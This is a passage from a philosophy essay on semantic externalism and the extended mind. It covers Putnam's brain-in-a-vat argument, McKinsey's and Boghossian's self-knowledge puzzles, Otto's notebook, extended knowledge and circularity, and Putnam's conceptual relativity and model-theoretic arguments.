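4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is true only if it is a brain in a vat-image. It is not, because it is in a real vat.
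5. When someone who is not in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that thought is false too.
6. So "I am a brain in a vat" is false whoever thinks it.

Someone might object to the second step that the brain is connected to a real vat, the one that keeps it alive. Putnam answers that the brain's word "tree" depends on that vat as much as its word "vat" does, so the connection cannot make "vat" refer to vats.

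The argument doesn't apply to everyone in a vat. Suppose a surgeon moved my brain into one last night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains that my words would keep their old meanings for some time. If I thought "I have hands", I would be thinking about hands, and I would be wrong. If I thought "I am a brain in a vat", I would be right. A sceptic can therefore avoid the argument by supposing that my brain was put in a vat recently.

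This version is less sweeping, however, because it casts doubt on where I am now, not on whether hands, trees or vats have ever existed. My word "vat" refers to vats only because I, or people I learned from, once interacted with the world that contains them. Kant's remark about dreams relies on past contact in the same way.

Another objection is that Putnam's argument proves something only about words, not about the world. He shows that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I must add that the sentence is true if I am one. A brain that had always been in a vat would accept this seemingly obvious premise in the same words, and could follow the whole argument to a true conclusion, but one about vat-images. Ludwig (1992) reports in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that many critics have replied that if Putnam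 were right, we could no longer know what our own words mean. Ludwig thinks this does not follow.

Putnam's defenders can point out that I worried about vats in my own language, and that the argument answers the worry I had in that language. This seems right, but the American philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that the sceptic can instead worry that I may lack the concepts I would need to think the truth about my own situation. Putnam's six steps don't rule this out, and they even describe a thinker to whom it has happened. The doubt is now a version of the limit claim, on which some truths about a thinker's situation may be beyond that thinker's reach, rather than a doubt about whether my beliefs are true. Putnam later argued, partly with results from mathematical logic, that the God's-eye view from which someone could state such truths makes no sense.

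### Chalmers's alternative

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees with Putnam that someone who has always been a brain in a vat is not massively deceived, but he doesn't think anyone can rule out being one. He thinks that having always lived in a simulation amounts to three hypotheses being true together. The first is that physical processes consist of computations at some level below the particles that physicists study. The second is that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world. The third is that the thinker's mind is also outside physical space and time but exchanges signals with the physical world. Chalmers argues that these hypotheses, alone or combined, don't imply that there are no tables. People who believe that God created the world still believe in tables, and so did Descartes, who thought that his mind was not physical.

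On this view, when a lifelong envatted thinker thinks "I have hair", the thought is true, and the hair consists of bits. The thinker is wrong only about what the hair is ultimately made of. Chalmers still held this position in his later *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, where he writes that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation.

Some philosophers dispute the claim that the two hypotheses are equivalent. Simulating a storm makes nobody wet, and one could say that simulating a table likewise does not make a table. Chalmers can answer that people inside the simulation have only ever used "table" for simulated tables. This answer is weaker for shape and distance. Some philosophers think that experience acquaints us directly with what it is for things to be a certain distance apart, and not merely with whatever regularly causes that experience. If they are right,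 an envatted thinker who judges that two trees are ten metres apart is mistaken, because the things in the computer that the thinker calls trees are not ten metres apart.

Even if Chalmers is right, the envatted thinker knows how things in their world behave and affect one another but not what those things are ultimately made of. Kant, as Rae Langton interprets him, describes the ordinary human situation in much the same way.

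### Learning about water from an armchair

Descartes's doubter knew what he was thinking while he suspended judgement about everything else. Externalists hold that what he is thinking depends partly on the things he doubts, which seems to put that knowledge at risk. In 1991 Michael McKinsey argued that externalists cannot accept all three of the following claims.

1. Oscar knows, without investigating his surroundings, that he is thinking that water is wet.
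2. It follows, by conceptual reasoning alone, that some particular fact about his surroundings holds, such as that water exists.
3. Nobody can know a fact like that without investigation.

If Oscar can know by reflection what he is thinking, and can deduce from this that water exists, then he can learn that water exists without investigating the world, which seems absurd.

Many externalists deny the second claim. Burge argues that people could think about water in a world that had none, if they had worked out that hydrogen and oxygen could form it. McKinsey's supporters, including Paul Boghossian and Jessica Brown, reply that thinking about water would still imply that water or a community with the concept of water exists, and that nobody should be able to learn this by reflection alone either. But reflection may not reveal whether a word is the kind whose meaning depends on a real substance.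 Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off, and it seemed as real to them as water.

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept the premises but deny that anyone could use them to learn the conclusion. In Wright's example, an onlooker sees someone mark a ballot paper. The onlooker concludes that she has voted, and it follows that an election is taking place. But the onlooker was entitled to think that she had voted only by already assuming there was an election. Similarly, if Oscar is entitled to assume that his word "water" expresses a proper concept only because he already assumes that there is water, he cannot cite his thought as evidence that there is water.

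This reply is a problem for anyone who also accepts Putnam's argument about vats. Putnam too starts from what I can know about my own words and draws a conclusion about where I am. If I may assume that my word "vat" refers to vats only because I already take myself to live among them, the argument gives me no new reason to believe that I do. Externalists who use Wright's point against McKinsey therefore have to consider it here as well.

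### Slow switching

Another problem for self-knowledge starts from a case that Burge introduced and Boghossian used against externalism in 1989. Secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he never notices. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O. After some years of drinking XYZ and discussing it with his neighbours, he uses the word for XYZ, and the thought he expresses with "water is wet" has changed. He cannot detect the change by reflection, so it seems he cannot know by reflection what he is thinking.

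Burge answers that some thoughts about one's own thoughts are self-verifying. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He has to think that water is wet to make this judgement, so the judgement is true. Both the thought and his report of it concern H₂O if he has always lived on Earth, and XYZ if he has spent years on Twin Earth. The same surroundings fix both what he is thinking and what he takes himself to be thinking, so the two cannot differ.

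Such judgements concern only what someone is thinking at that moment, where "thinking" means having the thought in mind, without necessarily believing it. They also do not help Oscar tell one sort of thought from the other. Similarly, a hiker lost in fog can say "I am here" and be right every time without knowing where she is. Burge accepts that Oscar cannot compare the two contents, but denies that he needs to in order to know what he is thinking, since people often know something without being able to rule out every imaginable look-alike.

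Boghossian supported this point with an argument about memory. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, then he still knows everything he used to know. After the switch he does not know that he once thought about H₂O, because he can no longer think about it, so he did not know it before the switch either.

The argument has a gap, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Someone who sees a barn from the road normally knows that it is a barn. If she then drives into a district full of painted barn fronts, she may no longer know that the building in front of her is a barn, although her memory is perfect. Burge replies instead that a memory that works properly preserves the original thought, which is still about H₂O. Peter Ludlow once held, but later gave up, the view that the memory itself changes. When Oscar recalls "as a child I thought water was delicious", he is now attributing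 to his younger self an opinion about XYZ, which that child had never tasted. Ludlow thought that this might not matter much, since memory should supply information that is useful where one lives now.

Switching may also be more common than it sounds. An American who settles in Britain and starts using the local word "chicory" could undergo a small switch without noticing. This would make it hard for them to compare what they mean now with what they used to mean, but they would still know that they are now thinking about salad.

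### Descartes's thinker and everyone else

In *Self-Knowledge and Inner Space*, Macdonald (2006) uses "fully Cartesian" for the idea of an inner realm whose contents would stay the same whatever lay outside it. If Putnam and Burge are right, no such realm contains our thoughts about water, elms or arthritis. Content externalists go further than Kant here, because for them it matters which outer things a mind has had contact with. Their argument may not apply to some thoughts, such as "I exist" or "two and three make five", or to narrow content, if there is any. But a thinker left with only these would know very little, and would have no beliefs about water to doubt.

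Where chemists grew up determines which liquid they mean by "water", but it doesn't affect what is true of that liquid, so impartial knowledge of water is still possible. If good chemists from Earth and Twin Earth met, they would disagree about what to call "water", but would soon settle this by adding subscripts to the word. They could then agree on the boiling point of each liquid at any pressure, and on which planet has which liquid.

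Externalism makes it easier to see how people with local and mistaken ideas can think about the same world as everyone else. Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew water's chemical composition. The man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh was wrong, and his doctor could correct him because they were both talking about the same disease.

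## The extended mind and extended knowledge

Content externalists can still hold that all thinking goes on in the head. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) proposed that some thinking does not. Clark and Chalmers called their view *active externalism* because it concerns things that contribute to a person's thinking as it happens, whereas the water in Putnam's example matters only through Oscar's past contact with it. If Oscar loses his pencil and paper during a long multiplication, he will probably get the answer wrong. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the pencil and paper can be part of his thinking, applying the constitution claim to things outside the body.

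### Turning shapes in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps at the bottom. A player can check whether a shape will fit by turning it in imagination or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning the shape on the screen takes about 300, including about 200 to select the button. They found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to get it into position. They call pressing it to find out an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world in order to make a mental task easier. Plugging a hole in a dam with cement is not an epistemic action, because the aim is only to fill the hole.

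Clark and Chalmers imagine a future Tetris player with a brain implant that rotates the shapes as fast as a computer does when an ordinary player presses a button. Most people would probably say that the implant does some of the player's thinking. The button triggers the same operation outside the skull, but its location can't settle whether that operation is also part of the player's thinking, because the dispute is about whether the skull marks the boundary of the mind. Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what became known as the *parity principle*, which holds that if part of the world does something we would readily call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

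Another difference is that players leave the button behind when they switch off the console but take the implant everywhere. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy for the idea that a mind consists of the abilities people always have with them. But people could carry a calculator everywhere too, and a module plugged into the brain only for geometry would still do some of the thinking while it was there. Clark and Chalmers think what matters is whether a resource is reliably available when the person needs it. The brain's abilities are not perfectly reliable either, since people sometimes sleep or get drunk.

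### Otto's notebook

The other main example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes there too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Philosophers call this a *standing* belief, as opposed to an *occurrent* one, which is currently in mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also had this standing belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as a memory does for Inga. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin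 Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks there, so he and Otto behave differently, unlike Putnam's twins.

Clark and Chalmers do not count everything that a person could look up. They list four features of Otto's case.

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

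Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether information must have been consciously endorsed in the past to count as a belief, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark lists only their other three conditions, which require a resource to be reliably available, easy to consult and trusted more or less automatically. He concludes that a book in a home library does not qualify. Google on a phone does not qualify either, because people do not accept everything they find there without question.

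According to Clark, the most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark replies that one could just as well say that Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her this way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same manner. This is a good reply if Otto uses his notebook that fluently, which Clark can stipulate because Otto is imaginary but would have to establish for a real person.

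### Coupling and constitution

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, reconstructs the argument. Its core has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining his behaviour as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in his brain are mental states.
3. Anything that plays the same explanatory part as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.
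4. So the entries in Otto's notebook are among his mental states.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think Clark and Chalmers have confused being connected to a process with being part of it. They call this the *coupling–constitution fallacy*. A thermometer in a cup of warm water affects the water and is affected by it, but nobody thinks the water is part of the thermometer. Some of Clark and Chalmers's wording in 1998 invites this charge, since they say that a two-way link with an external thing creates a cognitive system. But the argument above needs more than a link. The notebook counts because of the job it does, and the link matters because it makes the notebook Otto's rather than someone else's. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* contains a related defence. On this view, only reliable and lasting couplings count, and philosophers still have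 to say what makes a process cognitive.

Adams and Aizawa therefore need to show that the notebook does a different job from a memory, and they give two reasons. The first is that ink marks get their meaning from convention, whereas brain states have meaning without it. Clark doubts that this distinction is clear, but he thinks his view survives even if it is. Someone who pictures the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram is thinking, although the meaning of the overlap is conventional. If we met Martians whose brains stored pictures of printed words, we would count the pictures as part of their memory. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-conventional meaning.

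Their other reason is that human memory has regular quirks that notebooks lack. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, for example, and old associations interfere with new ones. The critics therefore doubt that any science could cover both memory and notebooks. Clark answers that the processes inside the head already differ greatly from one another. Those behind conscious seeing, for instance, may be quite unlike those that use vision to guide the hand.

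Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, thinks that the objection about quirks misreads the parity principle. On Wheeler's reading, we imagine the same process, with all its differences, going on in the head and judge whether it would be cognitive, so a notebook need not resemble a human brain. This seems right. If someone's brain stored lists perfectly, without favouring the first and last items, we would say that she had an unusually good memory. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), other philosophers, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, hold that tools extend thinking by complementing the brain and need not imitate it at all.

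But Wheeler also sees a gap in Clark's position. To judge whether a process would count as cognitive if it were inside the head, we need to know which features matter. Clark relies on everyday judgement, since he suspects that thinking is too mixed a collection of processes for any theory to define. Wheeler objects that everyday judgement already assumes that thinking happens in the head. He wants a scientific account of cognition that does not mention location, but does not offer one in the article. Without such an account, the parity principle shows that the notebook's location is a bad reason to exclude it, but does not give us enough reason to include it. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, suggests that biological memory also differs in reconstructing what it stores and regulating itself, which may matter more than list effects.

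### Two twins and one notebook

Gertler accepts that if Otto's standing beliefs are part of his mind, so is his notebook. But she concludes that neither is, because strictly speaking only occurrent states are mental.

One of her reasons concerns introspection. Suppose Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's, and they share a notebook and trust each other's entries completely. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, and either twin can find out what Otto believes by reading it. Yet people ordinarily think they have a special way of knowing their own minds.

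Gertler uses another case to answer the objection that only Otto can tell, just by reading, that the beliefs are *his*. Someone replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy in which one address is altered. Otto reads the copy and thinks he has found out what he believes. He is wrong, because an hour is too short for the copy to have become part of his mind. So Otto relies on an assumption about which notebook plays the right part in his life, and Ingo must make the same one.

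Her other main case is Elsa, who mistakes an evil demon for a kindly creature and willingly hands over control of her thoughts. The demon is always available, puts thoughts directly into her mind and leaves her no choice about accepting them. Since she also agreed to the arrangement, he arguably meets all four conditions. If Elsa then reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about this demon, but he is not outside her mind if he is part of it.

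Clark and Chalmers had already objected that a view like Gertler's reduces the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states". Gertler replies that the cars from one factory belong together because of the factory, although the factory is not a car. In the same way, a person's occurrent thoughts can belong together because one lasting body produces them. This may explain why they are all one person's thoughts, but on her view someone in dreamless sleep has no mind in the strict sense, only a body that will produce thoughts later. That is a serious drawback of excluding the notebook from the mind. Her argument from the shared notebook also allows a weaker conclusion, that we have special access to our conscious thoughts but not to everything in our minds; for example, our friends can sometimes tell better than we can whether we trust a colleague.

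### Knowing a fact and knowing where to find it

The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a more conservative alternative, that Otto's thinking is only embedded in his surroundings. On this view, Otto depends on the notebook, but it is not part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that their explanation is simpler, because the notebook is a constant in Otto's life and they don't need to mention it every time he acts. But both sides agree about every causal connection in Otto's case and predict the same behaviour, so watching him would not show who is right.

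However, they disagree about what Otto knows. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, illustrates this with experiments that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. Participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer, including one that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who thought the computer would delete the statements remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. Asking participants to remember the statements made no significant difference. In a further study, people who could not remember a statement tended to remember where the computer had saved it.

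Someone who has used a computer for years may remember which folder holds a fact but not the fact itself. On the extended view, if the computer has become part of her memory, she knows the fact before she opens the folder, whereas on the embedded view she knows only where to find it.

### Reliable processes and credit

*Reliabilism*, the best-known form of epistemic externalism, holds that whether a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, depends on whether it came from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view in the 1970s, took these processes to be inside the organism. But reliability does not require this, and a carefully kept notebook may be more reliable than most memories.

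The American philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a well-known counterexample. A man called TrueTemp has, without knowing it, a device in his head that gives him beliefs about the temperature around him. These beliefs are true and reliably formed, but most philosophers say that he does not know the temperature. Many of them add the condition that a person knows something only if getting it right is to that person's credit. On this *virtue-theoretic* view, knowledge comes from exercising one's own cognitive abilities, but TrueTemp passively receives his device's readings.

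The TrueTemp case supports part of Clark and Chalmers's view but is awkward for their argument. TrueTemp's device is inside his skull but does not seem to be his own ability, so being in the skull is not what makes a process part of someone's thinking. But Clark and Chalmers relied on our readiness to count the Tetris implant as part of the player's thinking. We presumably do so because the player knows about the implant and decides when to use it, not just because it is in the head.

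Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, holds that for someone to have knowledge, their ability must be a significant part of why their belief is true, but need not be the main part. People can therefore learn from an expert who did most of the work of finding something out, as long as they show some judgement about whom to believe. He also distinguishes two ways of using technology. Scientists who use a brain scanner well have *technologically facilitated* knowledge, because their own trained abilities explain much of their success and the scanner is a separate aid. In *extended* knowledge, the device is part of the ability that explains the success.

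This depends on what it takes for a device to become part of an ability. Pritchard uses Clark's three conditions, but he doubts that anyone could consult a notebook as fluently as a memory, and thinks that a future device wired into a person's thinking would be a clearer case. In 2010 he had argued that Otto must also have some idea that his source is reliable, since otherwise he would be no better off than TrueTemp. According to a 2018 review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he allows in a later chapter that a child could gain knowledge through night-vision glasses without reflecting on them at all. The two positions are consistent if the child's other senses provide a check on the glasses. A child who sees a clear path through the glasses and then walks into a branch will soon stop trusting them, whereas TrueTemp never connects his beliefs with any device.

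In *What "extended me" knows*, Clark (2015) gives a similar solution to a dilemma about extended knowledge. The more a tool seems to be part of someone's mind, the less that person attends to it, so the less room there seems to be for skill in handling it. Clark answers that the brain does much of the checking below awareness, by predicting what should come next.

Krist Vaesen argues that extended cognition refutes the credit condition. He imagines Sissi, an airport baggage screener. Her new scanner sometimes shows fake images of weapons to keep her alert, and as a result she spots a real gun she would probably have missed. Vaesen says that she knows about the gun, but that the credit belongs to the scanner or to whoever installed it. Wheeler replies that Vaesen counts any strong dependence on technology as extension. If the scanner is part of an extended Sissi, she deserves credit as that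 larger system. Pritchard's weaker requirement makes this reply unnecessary, because Sissi meets it by recognising the gun, whatever kept her alert.

Aizawa's example of Otis, a chemistry student who skips every class and smuggles note cards into the exam, is harder to dismiss. Otis says he knew the material because the cards meet Clark's conditions, but his teacher fails him anyway. Wheeler answers that Otis made the cards for one exam and had not made them part of his life. If he had relied on them for years, he might have grounds for an appeal. The teacher could still fail him, since she may have wanted to test what he could do without cards, whereas a driving examiner lets people wear their glasses. Failing him for that reason would not settle whether he knew the material.

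### How much would a phone owner know?

If Otto knows whatever is in his notebook, someone with a good phone may know an absurd amount. According to *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014), active externalism implies that people who routinely use mobile internet have millions of standing beliefs, including the birth dates of Moroccan politicians. Rupert raises a similar objection, known as *cognitive bloat*, about ordinary reference books. In his example, Telo has a normal memory and looks up phone numbers in a directory in his desk. It would be odd to say that Telo knows every number in the directory, yet if he carried it with him and trusted it completely, he would seem to meet Clark's three conditions.

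The condition that Clark dropped, past conscious acceptance, would exclude the directory because Telo never consciously accepted most of its entries. But it would also exclude many ordinary memories. I know that my neighbour's door is green, though I never consciously accepted it. Requiring past acceptance for notebooks but not for brains would abandon parity, and dropping the requirement for both would admit the directory.

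Digital tools complicate this, because people replace their phones and keep their data. If anything digital extends a person's knowledge, it is more plausibly software than a particular device, and whether it does could depend on the kind of software. A contacts list is much like Otto's notebook, because it contains numbers that its owner chose to save. A search engine returns what strangers have written, and a navigation app works out routes that nobody has considered before. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller examined how drivers use phone navigation and concluded that drivers have a duty to check it, especially when the stakes are high. A contacts list could therefore extend a person's knowledge even if the web does not.

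Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, give a different reason for taking extended knowledge seriously. Many philosophers hold that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it. Much of this must be standing knowledge, since a distracted driver can get home intentionally without thinking about the route. Now suppose that Inga and Otto each drive from New York to Los Angeles. Inga stays on the right motorway because she memorised the map, and Otto does so because of his notebook. It would be strange to say that only Inga is driving to Los Angeles intentionally. If Otto is too, some of the knowledge that his action requires is in the notebook. Some philosophers of action reject the premise that intentional action requires such knowledge. A defender of the embedded view could also say that Otto only needs to know each stretch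 of the route as he drives it.

Chatbots challenge the condition of automatic acceptance most. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss Digital Andy, a language model that draws on philosophical material stored outside it. They see similarities between how engineers build such systems and how the extended mind thesis describes people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly when people accept the AI's answers automatically. On this view, anyone who uses a language model well breaks Clark's condition, and the model is "consulted, not extended". This is a fair objection to the condition as Clark wrote it, though sensible people also question their own memories when the stakes are high. If the unnoticed checking Clark described in 2015 is enough, a tool can be checked and still extend the mind, but a chatbot's mistakes may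 be too fluent for such checking to catch.

### Can Otto vouch for his notebook?

Carter and Kallestrup argue in *Extended circularity* (2018) that Otto cannot meet a necessary condition for knowing anything through his notebook.

1. TrueTemp's device meets Clark's three conditions, but TrueTemp does not know the temperature.
2. He has never recognised that the device is reliable. So a resource becomes part of someone's ability to know only if that person endorses its reliability.
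3. A badly based endorsement does not help. If TrueTemp came to trust the device because of a message in a fortune cookie, he would be no better off. So the endorsement must itself come from a reliable source.
4. Otto's biological memory is unreliable, so an endorsement that he keeps there does not count.
5. The notebook is reliable, but using it to vouch for itself is circular. A guidebook to Rome does not become more trustworthy by containing the sentence "Everything in this book is reliable".
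6. So Otto cannot endorse the notebook in the right way.

Suppose Otto tries to test his notebook. He writes down twenty addresses on Monday, and overnight a prankster changes five of them. On Tuesday he wants to know whether the addresses are the ones he wrote. Since he cannot remember them, he can only compare the notebook with itself, and all twenty match. They would also match if nobody had changed any, so the test cannot show him whether the notebook has been altered.

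Otto could instead ask a trusted friend with a good memory to check the notebook and confirm that it is reliable. But he will soon forget this, and if he writes it down, he again relies on the notebook as evidence of its own reliability. Carter and Kallestrup also say that the endorsement has to be reasonable from Otto's own point of view, which they think he could hardly manage without drawing on his memory. They conclude that defenders of extended cognition have to solve this puzzle if Otto is to have knowledge, not that extended cognition is false.

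The puzzle is weaker than it looks, because Otto can compare the notebook with the world. When he stands outside the museum with the notebook open, he can check the address against the building without remembering that he wrote it down. He cannot keep a tally of such successes, but he can renew his endorsement each time he goes somewhere. This does not help him at home before he opens the notebook, when Clark and Chalmers say he already has the belief. He has no endorsement in mind then, but neither does Inga when she is thinking about something else.

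The proposed condition also has a problem. Carter and Kallestrup began by looking for a condition that would include Otto's notebook and exclude Telo's directory. The table shows the result for each of the three cases.

| | Trusted automatically | User accepted the contents in the past | User can properly endorse its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | yes | yes | not according to the puzzle |
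| Telo's directory | yes | mostly no | yes |
| TrueTemp's device | yes | no | no |

Telo has a good memory and plenty of evidence that directories are accurate, so he can easily endorse his directory. Requiring endorsement therefore correctly excludes TrueTemp's device, but it wrongly includes the directory and wrongly excludes the notebook.

### Is Inga any better off?

Most people never check their memories before relying on them, and small children could not. If knowledge from memory required endorsement, children would know very little. Carter and Kallestrup suggest two ways to avoid this result. The endorsement requirement might apply only to resources outside the body, or it might exempt anything that replaces a capacity people normally have from birth. The second suggestion would exempt Otto's notebook, which replaces ordinary memory, so the puzzle about Otto would not arise.

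Suppose that Inga does want to check her memory. She remembers parking on the third level, goes there and finds her car. One success is little evidence that her memory is reliable, and to count a hundred successes she has to remember them. She could record them in a diary, but she trusts the diary partly because she remembers keeping it carefully. Her position is much like Otto's, except that she has two sources to compare.

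Having a second, independent source makes a practical difference. Suppose Inga's memory and diary are each right about an address nine times out of ten, their mistakes are independent, and there are ten equally likely addresses. Both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both give the same wrong address with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.001. So when they agree, they are right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Otto gains nothing by reading his notebook twice, because the second reading always agrees with the first and the entry still has a 90 per cent chance of being right. But Inga's calculation assumes that both sources are fairly reliable and that their mistakes are independent, and she learned this through memory and perception.

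Some philosophers think this kind of circular reasoning is harmless. Michael Bergmann holds that an argument can use a source to support that same source as long as nobody involved doubts it, although the argument will never convince someone who does. Carter and Kallestrup answer that Otto could not even get from having no opinion about the notebook to trusting it, because he has to trust it to accept the premises. Paul Boghossian allows circular support where no other kind is possible, as with basic rules of logic. Carter and Kallestrup reply that this does not help Otto, because someone like Inga could check the notebook independently. But a psychologist could check Inga's memory too, so it is not clear why her memory should need less support than Otto's notebook. The NDPR reviewer similarly doubts that extended knowledge is any worse off, since circularity troubles most theories of knowledge.

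A knower can check any one of its instruments with the help of others, but it cannot check them all at once, because it would have no instrument left to do the checking. Formal results on what a physical system can learn about itself set further limits. A detached observer could not check all its instruments at once either, so having a body is not the cause of the problem. To compare Inga's memories with the facts, the observer would have to rely on its own way of registering the facts, and the reliability of that could be questioned too. Whether this limits knowledge depends on what knowledge requires. Reliabilists can say that Inga and Otto both know where the museum is if their sources are in fact reliable, even though neither can independently prove that they are. Anyone who requires independent endorsement of every source would have to deny knowledge to Otto, Inga and the detached observer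 alike.

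## Putnam's case against a God's-eye view

Putnam argued that we cannot make sense of a description of the world that does not depend on anybody's concepts. This is a more radical objection to the detached observer than that it could not check all its instruments at once. If he is right, embedded knowers lack standpoint-free knowledge only because no such knowledge is possible, just as an atlas lacks a flat map with no projection because no such map can be made.

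### Three theses

In *Two philosophical perspectives*, the third chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam defines metaphysical realism as the view that the world is a fixed totality of mind-independent objects, that it has one true and complete description, and that truth is some sort of correspondence between words or thoughts and external things.

Putnam thinks that to accept all three, we have to picture our words on one side and the objects on the other, and imagine seeing which words go with which objects. But we are among the objects, and we notice things about the others only through the concepts we have. We could see the match only from a God's-eye view, and he says there is none "that we can know or usefully imagine".

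Putnam had spelled out the package's most important consequence a few years earlier, in the lecture that became *Realism and Reason* (1977). If truth is correspondence to a world independent of us, it does not depend on evidence, so even a theory that passed every test people could ever devise might be false. Most realists find this obvious, as Putnam once had, but in the lecture he argued that it was incoherent.

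### Three coins or seven objects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a version of Putnam's best-known example. Ernie looks into a bag that holds only three coins and says it contains exactly three objects. Maxi accepts *mereology*, a theory of parts and wholes on which any two or more objects together make up a further object. She counts the coins *a*, *b* and *c*, then the sums *a*+*b*, *a*+*c*, *b*+*c* and *a*+*b*+*c*, and says there are seven objects.

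Ernie and Maxi agree about every coin, so examining the bag more closely will not settle how many objects it contains. Putnam concludes that the question "How many objects are there?" has an answer only within some way of counting, which he calls *conceptual relativity*. This is awkward for metaphysical realists, who believe in a fixed totality of objects, because such a totality should have a definite size.

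The obvious reply is that counting sums is a choice of language. Ernie uses "object" for ordinary things, while Maxi uses it for ordinary things and their sums. Maxi can report Ernie's finding by saying that there are three single coins, and Ernie can report hers by saying that there are seven ways to pick out at least one coin. Both reports are true. Similarly, a customer who counts two shoes and a shop assistant who counts one pair do not disagree about what is in the box. The philosopher Alan Musgrave makes a related point, that "object", unlike "book", is not a word for counting with. Someone who asks how many objects are on the table has not yet said what to count.

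Realists disagree about how much this reply concedes. Peter van Inwagen rejects it because he thinks the two descriptions are incompatible and cannot be equally good. Theodore Sider thinks one meaning of "there is" fits the world's structure better than its rivals. Eli Hirsch holds that in many such disputes each side speaks the truth in its own language, and that realists can accept this. Hirsch seems right about the coins, since nothing else that Ernie or Maxi believes depends on who is right about the sums. If so, conceptual relativity counts against the thesis that there is one complete description, but not against the thesis that coins exist independently of us.

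Putnam's 1977 paper gives a harder case, in which the world is a single straight line. On one account, the line contains points, which have no length. On another, it contains only stretches that have some length, and "point" is shorthand for a series of shorter and shorter stretches that close in on one place. On a third, it contains only stretches whose ends lie at rational positions, such as 1/2 or 7/5. In principle, someone could list all of those stretches one after another, but no list could include every point on a line. The accounts therefore disagree even about how many things there are, although the number is infinite on each.

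There are also several ways to translate the first account into the second. A point could be a series of stretches with lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or one with lengths 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. If the word "point" referred to something definite in the world, exactly one of these translations would preserve its reference, which is hard to believe.

Putnam once compared different correct theories of the world to maps of the earth in different projections. He gave up the comparison because he thought it left too little to say about the world itself. The comparison implies that any feature that varies from one correct theory to another belongs to the theory rather than the world, and if enough features vary, the world becomes like Kant's thing in itself.

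The comparison with maps is better than that suggests. On a Mercator map Greenland looks about as large as Africa, but anyone who knows the projection can work out the real areas. The three accounts of the line likewise agree about which stretches with rational endpoints overlap and how long each one is. A realist can say that these shared facts are the facts about the line. Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson defend a similar view of geometries that start from different basic objects. They regard these geometries as convenient ways of stating facts that a more comprehensive theory expresses in full. But geometry may be an unusually easy case, and nobody has shown that equally good theories always have this much in common.

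### A cat, a mat and a cherry

Putnam's other main argument, the *model-theoretic argument*, attacks the idea that truth is correspondence. A sentence can correspond to the facts only if its words stand for particular things, and Putnam asks what connects them. The natural answer, that "cat" stands for cats because this makes our sentences about cats true, is not enough, as the example of a very small world shows.

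Suppose the world contains only a cat named Felix, a mat and a cherry, and Felix is on the mat. Let the cherry stand in for Felix, Felix for the mat, and the mat for the cherry, and reinterpret every word to match.

| Word | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Felix | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | Felix |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | Felix to the mat | the cherry to Felix |

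On the swapped interpretation, "is on" refers to a new relation. A has this relation to B when the thing A stands in for is on the thing B stands in for. The cherry stands in for Felix, and Felix stands in for the mat. Since Felix is on the mat, the cherry has the new relation to Felix.

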